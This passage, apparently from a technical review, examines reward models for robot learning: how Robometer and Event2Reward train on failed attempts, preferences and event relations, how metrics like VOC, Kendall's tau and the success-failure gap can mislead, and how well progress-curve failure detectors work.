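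Tian and colleagues call these figures accuracy improvements, which could mean percentage points or relative gains. Based on the scores of the three reward models they tested without such prompts, a relative gain of 8% on picking and placing would be about 6 percentage points, and a relative gain of 10% on tool use would be 5 or 6. In either case, GVL would still misjudge many of the harder pairs.

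None of the three prompts used videos of successes instead of failures, so some of the gain may come from seeing the robot and the scene rather than a failure. In Ma and colleagues' test, a single successful example had already made GVL slightly better at detecting success. The failures also came from the tasks in the test, so the experiment shows that examples can help with a task on which robots have already failed, but not that they would help with a new one.

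### Objections to collecting bad data

Tian and colleagues want companies and laboratories to publish collections of failures as large as today's collections of demonstrations. They mainly ask these organizations to stop discarding failures from routine work, rather than to cause dangerous ones. They also consider four reasons this might be unnecessary or misguided.

One objection is that VLMs have already seen many failures, because their web training data contains accidents and mistakes. Tian and colleagues reply that general footage doesn't show which robot behaviours people would reject. The results with written descriptions support them, since the descriptions should have helped GPT-5 more if it could already recognise these failures and only needed a prompt. But GPT-5 mini came close to the best specialised model on RoboRewardBench, so general training may be enough for cruder failures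 such as handling the wrong object. Both VLMs date from August 2025, and newer ones may need fewer examples of failure.

Cameras miss forces, sounds and other evidence, but more videos could still help a reward model recognize visible failures, such as the lid hitting the bowl, because people judge these well without sensing the forces. No number of videos would teach a model to detect damage that leaves no visible trace, such as an internal crack caused by a gripper. Detecting such damage would require better sensors before more data.

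Nobody can collect enough failures to cover every danger, so a third proposal is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues reply that without failures, nobody can measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of failures that a model scores as successes. They are right about measurement, although it may take fewer failures than training does. If a model correctly rejects all of 300 randomly chosen failures, we can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate on failures of that kind is below 1%. Uncertainty estimates could still help in choosing which videos a person should check. They would be less useful when a robot smoothly opens the wrong drawer, because the motion looks familiar.

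Finally, engineers could write rewards that a program can verify, using a language such as signal temporal logic. It formally expresses conditions that must hold over time, such as "the lid never touches the bowl before it reaches the table". Tian and colleagues say such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but have been hard to scale to the open world. They expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other. That seems right, because a rule about the lid and the bowl would catch the collision that all three reward models missed. On a real robot, though, a program has to work out from sensor data whether the lid touched the bowl. If a learned vision model does that, engineers still need videos of collisions to find out how often it misses them.

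## Training objectives for failures whose progress is unknown

A laboratory that keeps its recordings of failures still needs training targets for them. A simulator can supply a progress value for every frame, but a camera on a real robot can't.

In the examples so far, progress is 0.1 after the cup falls back onto the table, but 0 would be just as easy to defend. If the cup rolled out of reach, the robot might be worse off than when it started. Annotators who disagreed about the number would probably still agree that an attempt that put the cup on the shelf went better, and that the robot was further along just before the drop than just after it.

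Two recent methods train on such judgments. The reward model Robometer (Liang et al.) learns from comparisons between whole attempts, and Event2Reward (Nie et al.) from comparisons between moments of the same attempt. Both still use elapsed time as the label for successful videos.

### Robometer's three losses

Liang and colleagues presented Robometer at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. The model builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with about four billion parameters. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. A learned marker follows each frame of the first video, and small networks use it to predict progress and success. These predictions can depend only on the current and earlier frames, so the score for frame 7 of the cup video can't reflect the drop in frame 8. A final marker with access to both videos produces the preference.

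The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

The progress loss uses the familiar target $t/T$ on successful videos. Instead of predicting one number, the model spreads probability over ten bins between 0 and 1. If $q_{t,i}$ is the target weight on bin $i$, shared between the two bins nearest to $t/T$, and $\hat q_{t,i}$ is the predicted weight, then

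$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q_{t,i}\log \hat q_{t,i}, \qquad \hat p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i\,\hat q_{t,i}$$

where $z_i$ is the centre of bin $i$ and $\hat p_t$ is the predicted progress. A distribution can represent two possibilities at once. If the gripper hides the cup, the model can put half the weight near 0.6, in case the robot still holds it, and half near 0.1, in case the cup has fallen. The reward is the average, however, and 0.35 would be wrong in either case.

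The success loss is a binary cross-entropy. The label $s_t$ is 1 for a finished task and 0 before that, $\hat s_t$ is the predicted probability of success, and the weights $w_t$ compensate for the scarcity of finished frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} = -\sum_t w_t\big[s_t \log \hat s_t + (1-s_t)\log(1-\hat s_t)\big]$$

Videos often keep running after the robot has finished, which makes both the progress and success labels wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore watched ten videos from each source, marked when the task was done, and set a single cutoff for that source, typically at 80 to 95% of the running time. Every frame after the cutoff counts as finished. Frames just before completion get no success label, because even a person might not be able to tell whether the robot has finished.

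The preference loss applies to the pair. If $z$ is the output at the final marker, then $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the predicted probability that the first video is better, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) & \text{if the second video is better} \end{cases}$$

Robometer processes the two videos together, so it can compare them directly. X-RLHF instead uses Bradley-Terry preferences, which give each video its own total and calculate the preference probability from the two totals. When Liang and colleagues switched Robometer to a Bradley-Terry loss with a separate score for each video, Kendall's tau on their test set fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

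In X-RLHF, a preference acts directly on the frame rewards, because the totals are sums of those rewards. In Robometer, no loss term links $z$ to the predicted progress $\hat p_t$, so a preference can change the progress predictions only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

### How Robometer pairs its videos

Robometer gets its training pairs in three ways. It predicts progress only for the first video in a pair, and since the worse video can come first, it can also need progress targets. These targets depend on the kind of pair.

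| Pair | Preferred video | Progress targets for the worse video |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes | The success, or the attempt with the higher human score | Usually none |
| Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them | The video that matches the instruction | 0 at every frame |
| A clip of a success, and the same clip rewound | The clip that plays only forwards | Fall while the clip runs backwards |

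A real failure usually contributes only the information that it went worse than another attempt. (The paper is inconsistent about RoboArena's human scores. One passage restricts them to choosing the better video, while another also uses them as targets for the last frame.)

A mismatched instruction gets a target of 0 even when part of what the robot did would help with the other task, so this target is cruder than the partial credit that Lee and colleagues gave. Half of the mismatched pairs combine videos from the same dataset, so that the model can't always use differences in scenery to spot the mismatch.

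Every clip has eight frames, whatever the length of the attempt, so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

The training collection, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 video-instruction pairs from 21 embodiments. Different camera views of one attempt can count as separate pairs. Only about 140,000 pairs come from collections that Liang and colleagues class as mixing good and bad attempts, so RBM-1M is still mostly successes even though it was built to include failures. Nearly three quarters of those 140,000 pairs are simulated, and pairs from real robots in mixed collections make up less than 4% of the total.

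Preferences also let the researchers use videos with unreliable endings. Operators of one two-armed robot stopped recording at such different times that its 108,118 videos were unsuitable for time labels, but the videos could still be used in preference pairs. But preferences have their own label errors. In the SOAR collection, a VLM had sorted robot attempts into successes and failures. Liang and colleagues used another VLM to check the labels and instructions, and discarded 45% of the attempts.

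### What preferences and failures added

Liang and colleagues tested reduced versions of Robometer on new recordings from three universities to see which parts of the training mattered. They give the size of this test set as 976 videos in one part of the paper and 571 in another.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress prediction only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
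| With preferences, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time, computed here only on successful videos. Kendall's tau compares the order of the final scores with the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. The gap is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

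The VOC barely changes, which is expected because it involves no failures. Someone choosing between these models by VOC would see no reason to add preferences, although the version without them hardly separated success from failure. The 0.93 may also be too high, since the paper's results for six separate groups of recordings average 0.81, mainly because the correlation was only 0.20 on one robot. Tau rises substantially. Without ties, a tau of 0.31 would mean that about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82%.

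Two thirds of the increase in the gap came before Liang and colleagues added any failed attempts, when the worse videos were rewound clips and videos of other tasks. In a second set of tests, they removed one kind of pair at a time from the full model. The gap fell from 0.32 to 0.15 without rewound clips, to 0.24 without pairs of different quality, and to 0.26 without pairs of different tasks. Artificial failures therefore contributed at least as much as recorded ones.

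Rewound clips come with falling progress targets, while a recorded failure usually comes with only a preference. Leaving out the rewound clips therefore removes both a set of preferences and the model's only direct examples of falling progress. The test can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show that real failures are less informative than rewound clips.

A gap of 0.32 is also modest. If successes ended at 0.9 on average, failures would end at 0.58, far above the 0.1 appropriate for a dropped cup. Some failures warrant partial credit, but a robot could still collect a lot of reward without finishing the task.

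The preference output identified the better attempt in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality. This is close to the 82% implied by the final progress scores, which suggests that learning to compare videos also shaped the model's progress predictions. Accuracy was 97.6% for videos of different tasks, but those tasks could be as different as folding a towel and stirring a pot. Robometer did far worse on the wrong-drawer attempts in the study by Luo and colleagues, where the two tasks look almost the same.

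### Events inside a trajectory

A judgment on a whole attempt doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that progress rises to 0.9 in the cup video. Halving every prediction would lower the final score to 0.45, well below a successful attempt's score, so the model would rank the two attempts correctly. But the prediction would still rise from 0.30 to 0.35 when the cup drops. If the robot's reward is the change in predicted progress, the robot would still be rewarded for dropping the cup.

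Nie and colleagues therefore label events within the attempt. An annotator marks a reference frame $a$, usually the last frame before the attempt stopped going well, and the frames to compare with it. If the robot recovers from a setback, the annotator also marks a recovery frame $r$. Each kind of event has its own penalty on the progress $p_t$ predicted for the compared frames.

| Event | Example from their recordings | Penalty on frame $t$ |
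|---|---|---|
| Stall in a successful attempt | A fork stays on the table through repeated grasps, then goes into the box | $\big[\lvert p_t-\bar p_a\rvert-0.02\big]_+^2$ |
| Setback with recovery | A banana falls onto the counter, and the robot picks it up again | $\big[p_t-\min(\bar p_a,\bar p_r)+m_e\big]_+^2$ |
| No further progress | The robot lifts a cup to a storage box but never puts it in | $\big[p_t-\bar p_a\big]_+^2$ |
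| Setback without recovery | A carrot falls from the gripper and stays on the table | $\big[p_t-\bar p_a+0.1\big]_+^2$ |

The symbol $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes the penalty a hinge loss, which stays at zero until a prediction crosses a limit and then grows. The bars over $\bar p_a$ and $\bar p_r$ mean that each training update treats these scores as fixed. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the penalty for a drop by raising the score before it.

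The cup video shows a setback without recovery, and frame 7 is the reference. Here are the penalties for the three predicted curves from the earlier example and for a fourth that falls only slightly.

| Predicted curve | Frame 7 | Frame 8 | Frame 9 | Frame 10 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keeps rising | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.097 |
| Stays level | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.010 |
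| Falls slightly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the rising curve, frame 8 exceeds its limit by $0.7-0.6+0.1=0.2$, which gives a penalty of 0.04. The next two frames give penalties of 0.09 and 0.16. Computing these penalties doesn't require a label for how much progress was lost in the drop.

In the last row, avoiding that decision means that a prediction of 0.5 after the drop gets no penalty, although the true value is 0.1. Nie and colleagues chose the margin of 0.1 as a training setting, not as an estimate of the progress lost. The model learns that the drop reduced progress, but has to infer the size of the reduction from its other training data.

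If the robot picks the cup up again and the model scores the recovery frame at 0.55, the limit for the frames in between is 0.45, which is 0.1 below the lower reference. The margin $m_e$ is the smaller of 0.1 and half the lower reference score. It shrinks when that score is close to 0 because a prediction can't fall below 0.

The full objective combines these penalties, averaged over each event and then over events, with time labels for successful videos that contain no events:

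$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trend}}$$

The trend loss trains the model to predict whether progress is rising, holding steady or falling over the last five frames. Most of its examples come from successful videos played forwards, frozen or reversed.

### Who decides what happened

Relations require more annotation than preferences because an annotator has to watch the video and mark times. A preference between a success and a failure needs only the two outcomes, which many datasets already record.

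Nie and colleagues started with about 99,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592. Of these, 46,958 (65%) were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a VLM from OpenAI, marked likely events in each recording, then examined those stretches in more detail. People annotated every retained recording without seeing the model's labels, and other reviewers settled disagreements.

The rules are based on the state of the task, not the robot's motion. A missed grasp isn't a setback, because it undoes no progress. Waiting counts as a stall only if the task doesn't require it. A robot that starts moving again has recovered only once it has restored the progress it lost.

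On the 8,146 RoboArena recordings in the collection, the model and the human annotator chose the same main category 88% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete labels and backed the human annotator in 1,079 and the model in 230. Of 800 audited recordings on which the two had agreed, 26 needed correcting. These figures are encouraging for the final labels, but using the model's annotations alone would probably have let in many more errors.

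Annotating a new task takes much less work. Marking the events in five imperfect attempts took about one minute with the researchers' tool.

### Time labels, preferences and relations compared

Nie and colleagues compared the kinds of supervision by training five copies of the same Qwen3-VL-4B model on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The model had already learned time labels from 2,000 clean successes, and each copy received another 2,000 training updates. Preferences and relations came from the same 2,559 additional attempts, of which 1,720 were failures and 839 were successes with stalls or setbacks. The researchers switched off the trend loss so it couldn't affect the comparison.

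They then used each model to train policies on four of the tasks, with five runs per task. The robot received a reward for success plus the change in predicted progress. Results are reported as the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over training. A policy that fails for the first half of training and then succeeds 80% of the time would score 40%.

| Further training | Learning-curve area (standard deviation) | Relations satisfied | Range of predictions |
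|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% (10.1) | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and preferences | 19.4% (14.3) | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Relations only | 8.3% (7.9) | 58.9% | 0.0021 |
| Time labels and relations | 36.7% (7.8) | 54.5% | 0.510 |
| Same data mixture, relation loss off | 19.1% (7.6) | 44.9% | 0.582 |

Policies trained without any progress reward scored 14.9%. Time labels helped a little, adding preferences to them gave no further gain on average, and relations nearly doubled the result. The advantage disappeared in the last row, the most useful control, where the model sampled its training data in the same way as the model in the row above but was trained without the relation loss.

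On held-out attempts at the ten tasks, the preference model picked the success over the failure 95% of the time. Nie and colleagues note that the policies used only the progress predictions, not these comparisons. As in Robometer, the preference loss could affect those predictions only through the shared network.

The range of predictions helps explain why training on relations alone failed, but the share of relations satisfied needs careful interpretation. The researchers measured it on 46 attempts with a setback and no recovery. For each attempt, they compared the score at a reference frame before the setback with the scores at 16 later frames, and counted how often the later score was lower. Random scores would give about 50%. Time labels alone gave 41.6%, which is consistent with predictions tending to rise over time. The best combination gave only 54.5%, so nearly half the later frames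 still scored no lower than the reference frame.

### Correct order on a vanishing scale

The model trained only on relations scored best on order but produced the worst policies. Almost all its predictions were between 0.001 and 0.005, and they typically varied by only 0.0021 within an attempt. In one failed attempt, it correctly put 15 of 16 later frames below the reference, with scores between 0.0013 and 0.0036. The change in predicted progress therefore added very little to the reward, so a policy had little to learn from before its first success.

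The scale may have collapsed because the model can avoid most of the penalties by giving every frame the same score, very close to 0. The penalties for stalls and for no further progress are then zero. The penalty for a setback with recovery is almost zero, because its margin shrinks with the reference scores. The main remaining penalty is for setbacks without recovery, at about 0.01 per frame.

Nothing in the loss raises the reference scores, because each update treats them as fixed. Penalties lower the scores after a setback, and since one network produces all the scores, the references probably fall too. Only the stall penalty can raise a score, and never above its reference. The model had learned an adequate range of scores from its time labels, but lost it during the further training.

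Time labels prevent this collapse because they require a score near 0 at the start of a successful video and 1 at the end. These labels are inaccurate during setbacks, but they set the scale on which relations can then lower a score. Nie and colleagues didn't test whether multiplying the relation-only predictions by a large constant would make them useful. It would probably also have amplified a lot of noise, because the predictions put 58.9% of comparisons in the right order.

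### Why the two papers disagree about preferences

Liang and colleagues found large gains from trajectory preferences, while Nie and colleagues found none. The experiments differ in so many ways that both findings could be right.

| | Robometer's ablation | Event2Reward's ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Over a million videos from many robots | About 4,600 simulated attempts at ten tasks |
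| Worse video in a pair | Real or simulated failure, other task, or rewound clip | Failed attempt at the same task |
| Pairs seen in training | About 416,000 | 28,000 |
| Test | New scenes with real robots | Four of the training tasks |
| Main measure | Order and gap of final scores | Success of policies during training |

The most important difference may be which videos were paired. Nie and colleagues paired only successes and failures of the same task. They did not use rewound clips, which made the largest difference to Robometer, or videos of other tasks. Those are the two kinds of pair in which the worse video has its own progress targets. Nie and colleagues therefore tested the part of Robometer's method in which a preference has the least direct effect on predicted progress.

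The amount of training could matter too. When Liang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the original Qwen3-VL on about 10,700 attempts, most of them failures, tau reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Robometer, which had already trained on RBM-1M, reached about 0.8 after the same fine-tuning. The shared network may need to train on many comparisons before they improve its progress predictions.

The measures also test different abilities. A model can rank attempts well by lowering all its scores for a bad one, as in the example of the halved curve, without getting the direction of change right at the drop. Robometer's ablation measures ranking, while Event2Reward's policies depend on getting the direction right. In one robot experiment, Liang and colleagues added the predicted progress to the reward, rather than its change, so lower scores throughout a failed attempt would affect the reward more. Their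 ablation also included policy training on two simulated tasks, where policies learned faster with the full model than with the reduced versions, so using preferences and failures together improved policy learning as well as rankings.

Nie and colleagues' result for preferences is also uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between time labels with and without preferences is about 8 percentage points, so a true gain of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The preference model scored higher than time labels alone on one task (16.1% against 6.6%) and lower on another (24.4% against 37.0%). The advantage of the relation loss over the control without it is clearer, at 17.6 points with a standard error of about 5. But the researchers trained only one reward model for each version, so the five runs don't show how much the results would vary with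 retraining.

Both ablations come from the researchers who designed the favoured method. Nie and colleagues, a competing group, tested the released Robometer on the same four tasks without adapting it, and it scored 20.8%, about the same as time labels. The comparison was uneven, because Robometer's million training videos included LIBERO-10, but the other models had just been trained only on it.

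A fair test would train four versions of the same starting model on the same videos, using preferences, relations, both or neither. The preference versions would use all of Robometer's kinds of pair, and the relation versions would get the same rewound clips and mismatched instructions. Each version would need several reward models trained from different random seeds. The test should measure final rankings, changes in progress at annotated setbacks, and the performance of policies trained on progress as well as on its changes. Since relations take longer to label, the comparison should also hold annotation time constant. The version with both kinds of label may be the most useful to try, because recordings often already include the outcomes needed for preferences, and neither paper includes such a version.

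## Finding errors in predicted reward curves

Detecting a robot's failure is easy to confuse with detecting an error in the predicted reward curve. If we trust the model, we can use the curve to see that the robot failed, and then stop the robot or discard the video. But we can't tell from the curve alone whether it is wrong. Suppose the predicted progress in the cup video rises to 0.6 and stays there. The robot may be holding the cup still, or it may have dropped the cup without the score changing, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

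Telling the two apart requires information from outside the curve, such as a record of how the attempt ended, the judgment of a person who watched the video, another camera view, or a separate prediction of failure.

### What each shape can mean

Most shapes fit at least two explanations, one in which the model is right and one in which it is wrong.

| Shape | If the model is right | If the model is wrong | A useful check |
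|---|---|---|---|
| Late spike | The last step completed the task | A failed ending looks like a successful one | Compare the last frames with a known success |
| Plateau | The robot stalled, or the task required a wait | The score kept its value after a drop | Watch the frames where the plateau begins |
| Oscillation | The robot kept gaining and losing progress | The scores are noisy, or the gripper keeps hiding the object | Score a second camera view |
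| No drop | The robot lost no progress | The score didn't respond to a setback | Have a person mark any setbacks |
| High flat line | The task was already done when the video began | The score depends on the scene, not the task | Score the video with another instruction |
| Nearly constant output | Little changed during the attempt | The scale of the predictions collapsed | Compare the range with that on known successes |

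Mattson and colleagues saw a late spike when XIRL, trained on mixed videos, scored a failed attempt. But a curve can also rise late for a good reason. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plots the predictions of a model that scores a robot's progress as it works. In a reed-cutting task, the score stayed near zero for 15 seconds while the hand approached and lined up, then rose in two steps as the robot made the cuts. The rise is credible because it coincides with a change in the reeds.

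A plateau may come from the model's output format or from the instruction. RoboReward gives only whole grades, so its curve can move only in steps. Liang and colleagues tested their model, Robometer, on a video of a robot making coffee. Its predicted progress stagnated and occasionally fell when the instruction was brief, but kept rising when the instruction spelled out the steps. Scoring a video again with a fuller instruction can help show whether the robot actually stalled.

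In another of their examples, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder. Robometer's predicted progress fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. RoboReward's score was wrong there, but predicted progress can also fail to fall because the model never received the frames that showed the mistake. Liang and colleagues' model takes at most eight frames per video by default in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 30-second video are about four seconds apart, long enough for a robot to drop something and pick it up again. *D&A* (2026), which introduces another robotic reward model, samples one frame in 60, with a minimum of eight, to capture subtler details.

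LeRobot returns only the score for the last frame. To get a curve, a user has to score longer and longer portions of the video, each ending at the frame whose score is needed.

Scoring a video with the instruction for a different task can expose errors without anyone judging the attempt, because the score should fall. Liang and colleagues scored each video in a sample of successes against every task's instruction, then measured the share of the total reward that went to videos paired with their own instructions. A model that only counted frames would spread its reward evenly across the instructions.

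Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should barely change the predicted reward curve. *D&A* scores each of its videos with ten versions of the instruction, one written by hand and nine paraphrased by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. If two versions produce very different curves, at least one of the curves is wrong. Similar curves don't prove that the model is right, though, because a model that only counts frames would produce the same curve for every version.

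### Three measures and what they miss

Nobody can inspect thousands of curves, so researchers summarise them in numbers. With $\hat p_t$ as the predicted progress at frame $t$, value-order correlation (VOC) is

$$\text{VOC} = \operatorname{corr}\big((1, \dots, T),\, (\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_T)\big)$$

Ma and colleagues computed VOC from the ranks of the predictions, while Liang and colleagues used the predictions themselves. If predicted progress over ten frames is $(t/10)^4$, so that most of the rise comes at the end, the rank correlation is 1 but the ordinary correlation is 0.88. VOC figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

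By either method, the true progress curve of the dropped cup has a VOC of 0.13. But researchers usually compute VOC on successful videos, where predictions that follow elapsed time score high. A model that only counts frames and returns $t/T$ gets a VOC of 1 on every successful video. It also gives the last frame of the dropped cup video a score of 1.0.

Even when the robot succeeds, a correct model can have a lower VOC than the frame counter. In one recording annotated by Nie and colleagues, a robot putting loose fruit in a basket had a piece fall back onto the table, then picked it up and finished the task. Suppose the true progress in such a video is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A model that predicts these values exactly has a VOC of 0.81, which is lower than the frame counter's, so selecting the model with the higher VOC would select the frame counter.

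For Kendall's tau, Liang and colleagues use a version called tau-a, which for $n$ attempts at the same task is

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the final scores put in the right order and $D$ is the number they put in the wrong order. A tie in the scores adds to neither. The success-failure gap is simply the difference between the two groups' average final scores.

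Here is how four imaginary models would do on a failure, a partial success and a success.

| Model | Failure | Partial success | Success | Tau | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Counts frames | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right order, tiny differences | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Wrong order among the poor attempts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

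Tau can't distinguish the accurate model from one that scores a complete failure at 0.90. The gap can, but it is an average and can hide individual errors. If two failures end at 0 and 0.9 and every success ends at 0.95, the gap is 0.5, which looks fine even though one failure scored almost as high as a success.

A model can also do better than another on VOC but worse on tau and gap. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on robot failures and successes, its VOC was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Robometer without any such fine-tuning. But Qwen3-VL's tau was 0.10 against Robometer's 0.44, and its gap was 0.008 against 0.141. Qwen3-VL's scores rose over time, but almost as far in failures as in successes.

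*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on new scenes. Two versions of a model called Cosmos-Reward had VOCs of 0.95 and 0.94, about the same as Robometer's 0.94. But their taus were only 0.47 and 0.38, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

None of the three measures locates an error within a failed attempt. Tau and the gap use only final scores, so neither would detect a premature 0.95 at frame 7 of the cup video. Finding that error requires labels for individual frames. A person could mark frame 7 as unfinished and frame 8 as a setback, and a test could then check how high the score is before the drop and whether it rises or falls afterwards.

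Some researchers also use VOC to pick training videos, assuming that good attempts produce steadily rising scores. How well this works depends on the scoring model. Liang and colleagues tried it on two tasks, using a collection that held three successes, two suboptimal attempts and two failures for each task, along with videos of other tasks. For each task, they kept the five videos with the highest VOC. Using Robometer's scores, they selected the three successes and two suboptimal attempts for both tasks. Using RoboReward's scores for the task of unzipping a pencil case, they selected two failures and three videos of other tasks.

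### Robometer's failure detector

Liang and colleagues also use the curve to detect robot failures. Their detector computes the ordinary correlation between predicted progress and time over a short window of recent frames. A value near 1 means that predicted progress is rising steadily, and a negative value means that it tends to fall. The detector flags a failure at the first frame where the correlation drops below a threshold. In all their illustrated examples, the threshold is -0.5, and the window is five frames in all but one, which uses nine.

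Here is the detector with those settings on the true curve of the cup.

| Frames in the window | Progress | Correlation with time | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.00 | No |
| 4 to 8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | -0.16 | No |
| 5 to 9 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | -0.69 | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | -0.83 | Yes |

The cup is on the table in frame 8, but the alarm comes in frame 9 because the first window with the drop still contains four frames of rising progress. The one-frame delay may not matter for sorting videos, but it may matter for stopping a robot, depending on how often the model scores a frame.

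The alarm depends on the prediction being right. The correlation stays at 1 for the wrong curve that keeps rising through the drop, and it never turns negative for the curve that stays level at 0.6. A prediction that falls only to 0.5 also produces no alarm in this video, because the correlation gets no lower than -0.35 by frame 10. That prediction would satisfy the penalty that Nie and colleagues use for a setback.

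Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. A slow slide from 0.60 to 0.56 over five frames has a correlation of -1 and triggers the detector, although it may mean nothing. The detector could also respond to a model with nearly constant output, like the one Nie and colleagues trained only on relations, if its tiny changes went in the right direction.

Stalls are harder to detect this way. If the predictions in a window are exactly equal, the correlation is undefined. If they vary slightly, the correlation depends on the noise. With independent, normally distributed noise around a flat curve, the correlation in a five-frame window falls below -0.5 about 20% of the time. A long stall would therefore soon be flagged, but so would a long wait that the task requires. Errors in real predictions are probably similar from one frame to the next, so the actual rate could be quite different.

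Liang and colleagues give examples of detected stalls and detected attempts with the wrong object. In the wrong-object attempts, predicted progress stays low throughout, and they don't explain how a correlation threshold catches a flat, low curve. A separate limit on the final score would test for such attempts more directly.

*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) addresses stalls more directly, using predicted progress to decide when a robot should try to recover. The method treats a single step with little progress as weak evidence of a stall, since the cause could be noise in the reward model or a careful movement in contact with an object, so it looks for several such steps in a row. It also checks whether the robot has gone a long time without exceeding its previous best progress, which catches a robot that oscillates without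 getting anywhere. Recovery then starts only if the robot's current state permits it.

The comparison with the earlier best would eventually flag both the correct cup curve and the one that stays level, because neither goes above 0.6 again. So a stall detector can sometimes find a failure even when the model missed the drop that caused it, but it would not flag the curve that keeps rising.

Robometer's detector also uses the separate prediction of success. If the predicted probability is at least 0.5, the detector counts the attempt as a success, whatever the correlation was. This override makes sense when a robot drops the cup, picks it up and finishes the task. But if the model wrongly predicts success, the override cancels a correct alarm. The detector also counts an attempt with no alarm as a success, so it would accept the dropped cup given either of the wrong curves.

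### The test on 100 attempts

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on 100 attempts by one robot arm at seven tasks, in scenes absent from Robometer's training data. The robot succeeded in 30 attempts and failed in 70. About half the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. In the others, the robot stalled or stopped too early.

The true positive rate is the share of failures that the detector flags, and the true negative rate is the share of successes that it accepts. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, with the true positive rate $R$:

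$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the precision. These are the averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| VLAC | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

An F1 of 0.81 is about what a detector would score by raising the alarm every time. With 70 failures and 30 successes, such a detector would have a precision of 0.70 and a true positive rate of 1, for an F1 of 0.82. Averaging over tasks changes this figure only slightly. The F1 is therefore useful only together with the true negative rate, which would be zero for that detector.

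The F1 for VLAC, an earlier model that predicts both actions and rewards, also isn't comparable with Robometer's. On a task in which the robot moved a computer mouse, VLAC flagged every failure and still got an F1 of 0, which is impossible if the F1 was computed for failures. The figures fit an F1 computed for successes. If it were computed for failures from the average rates, VLAC's F1 would be about 0.81, the same as Robometer's, even though VLAC rejected nine successes in ten.

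A fairer summary is the average of the two rates, which is 0.5 for any detector that always gives the same answer. This average is about 0.74 for Robometer, 0.66 for RoboReward-4B, 0.60 for GPT-5 mini and 0.53 for VLAC. Robometer still comes first, but the margin is modest and the test is small. With only about four successes per task, one false alarm can change a task's true negative rate by 25 percentage points.

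Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the robot had to move a banana, Robometer flagged every failure and accepted 75% of the successes. On towel folding, where its F1 was 0.58, it flagged 54% of the failures and accepted 56% of the successes, which is close to chance.

At these rates, most alarms would be false for a robot that rarely fails. If it failed in 100 of 1,000 attempts, a detector with the average rates would flag 77 failures and 270 successes, so only 22% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends a video to a person for review, but not if it stops the robot each time.

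### A failure that scored almost like a success

The curves that Bi and colleagues plotted include a harder case. Their model, Motus2, proposes actions, predicts the video that would result and scores how well the task is going. The training target for the score is a share of the time remaining. If a segment of length $\Delta t$ starts at time $t$ in a successful video of length $T$, its target is

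$$\frac{\Delta t}{T-t}$$

and a segment from a failed video gets the negative of this. For example, a ten-second segment that starts halfway through a 100-second video gets 0.2 if the attempt succeeded and -0.2 if it failed. The scores therefore run from -1 to 1. Bi and colleagues warn that they are meant for ranking attempts and aren't probabilities of success.

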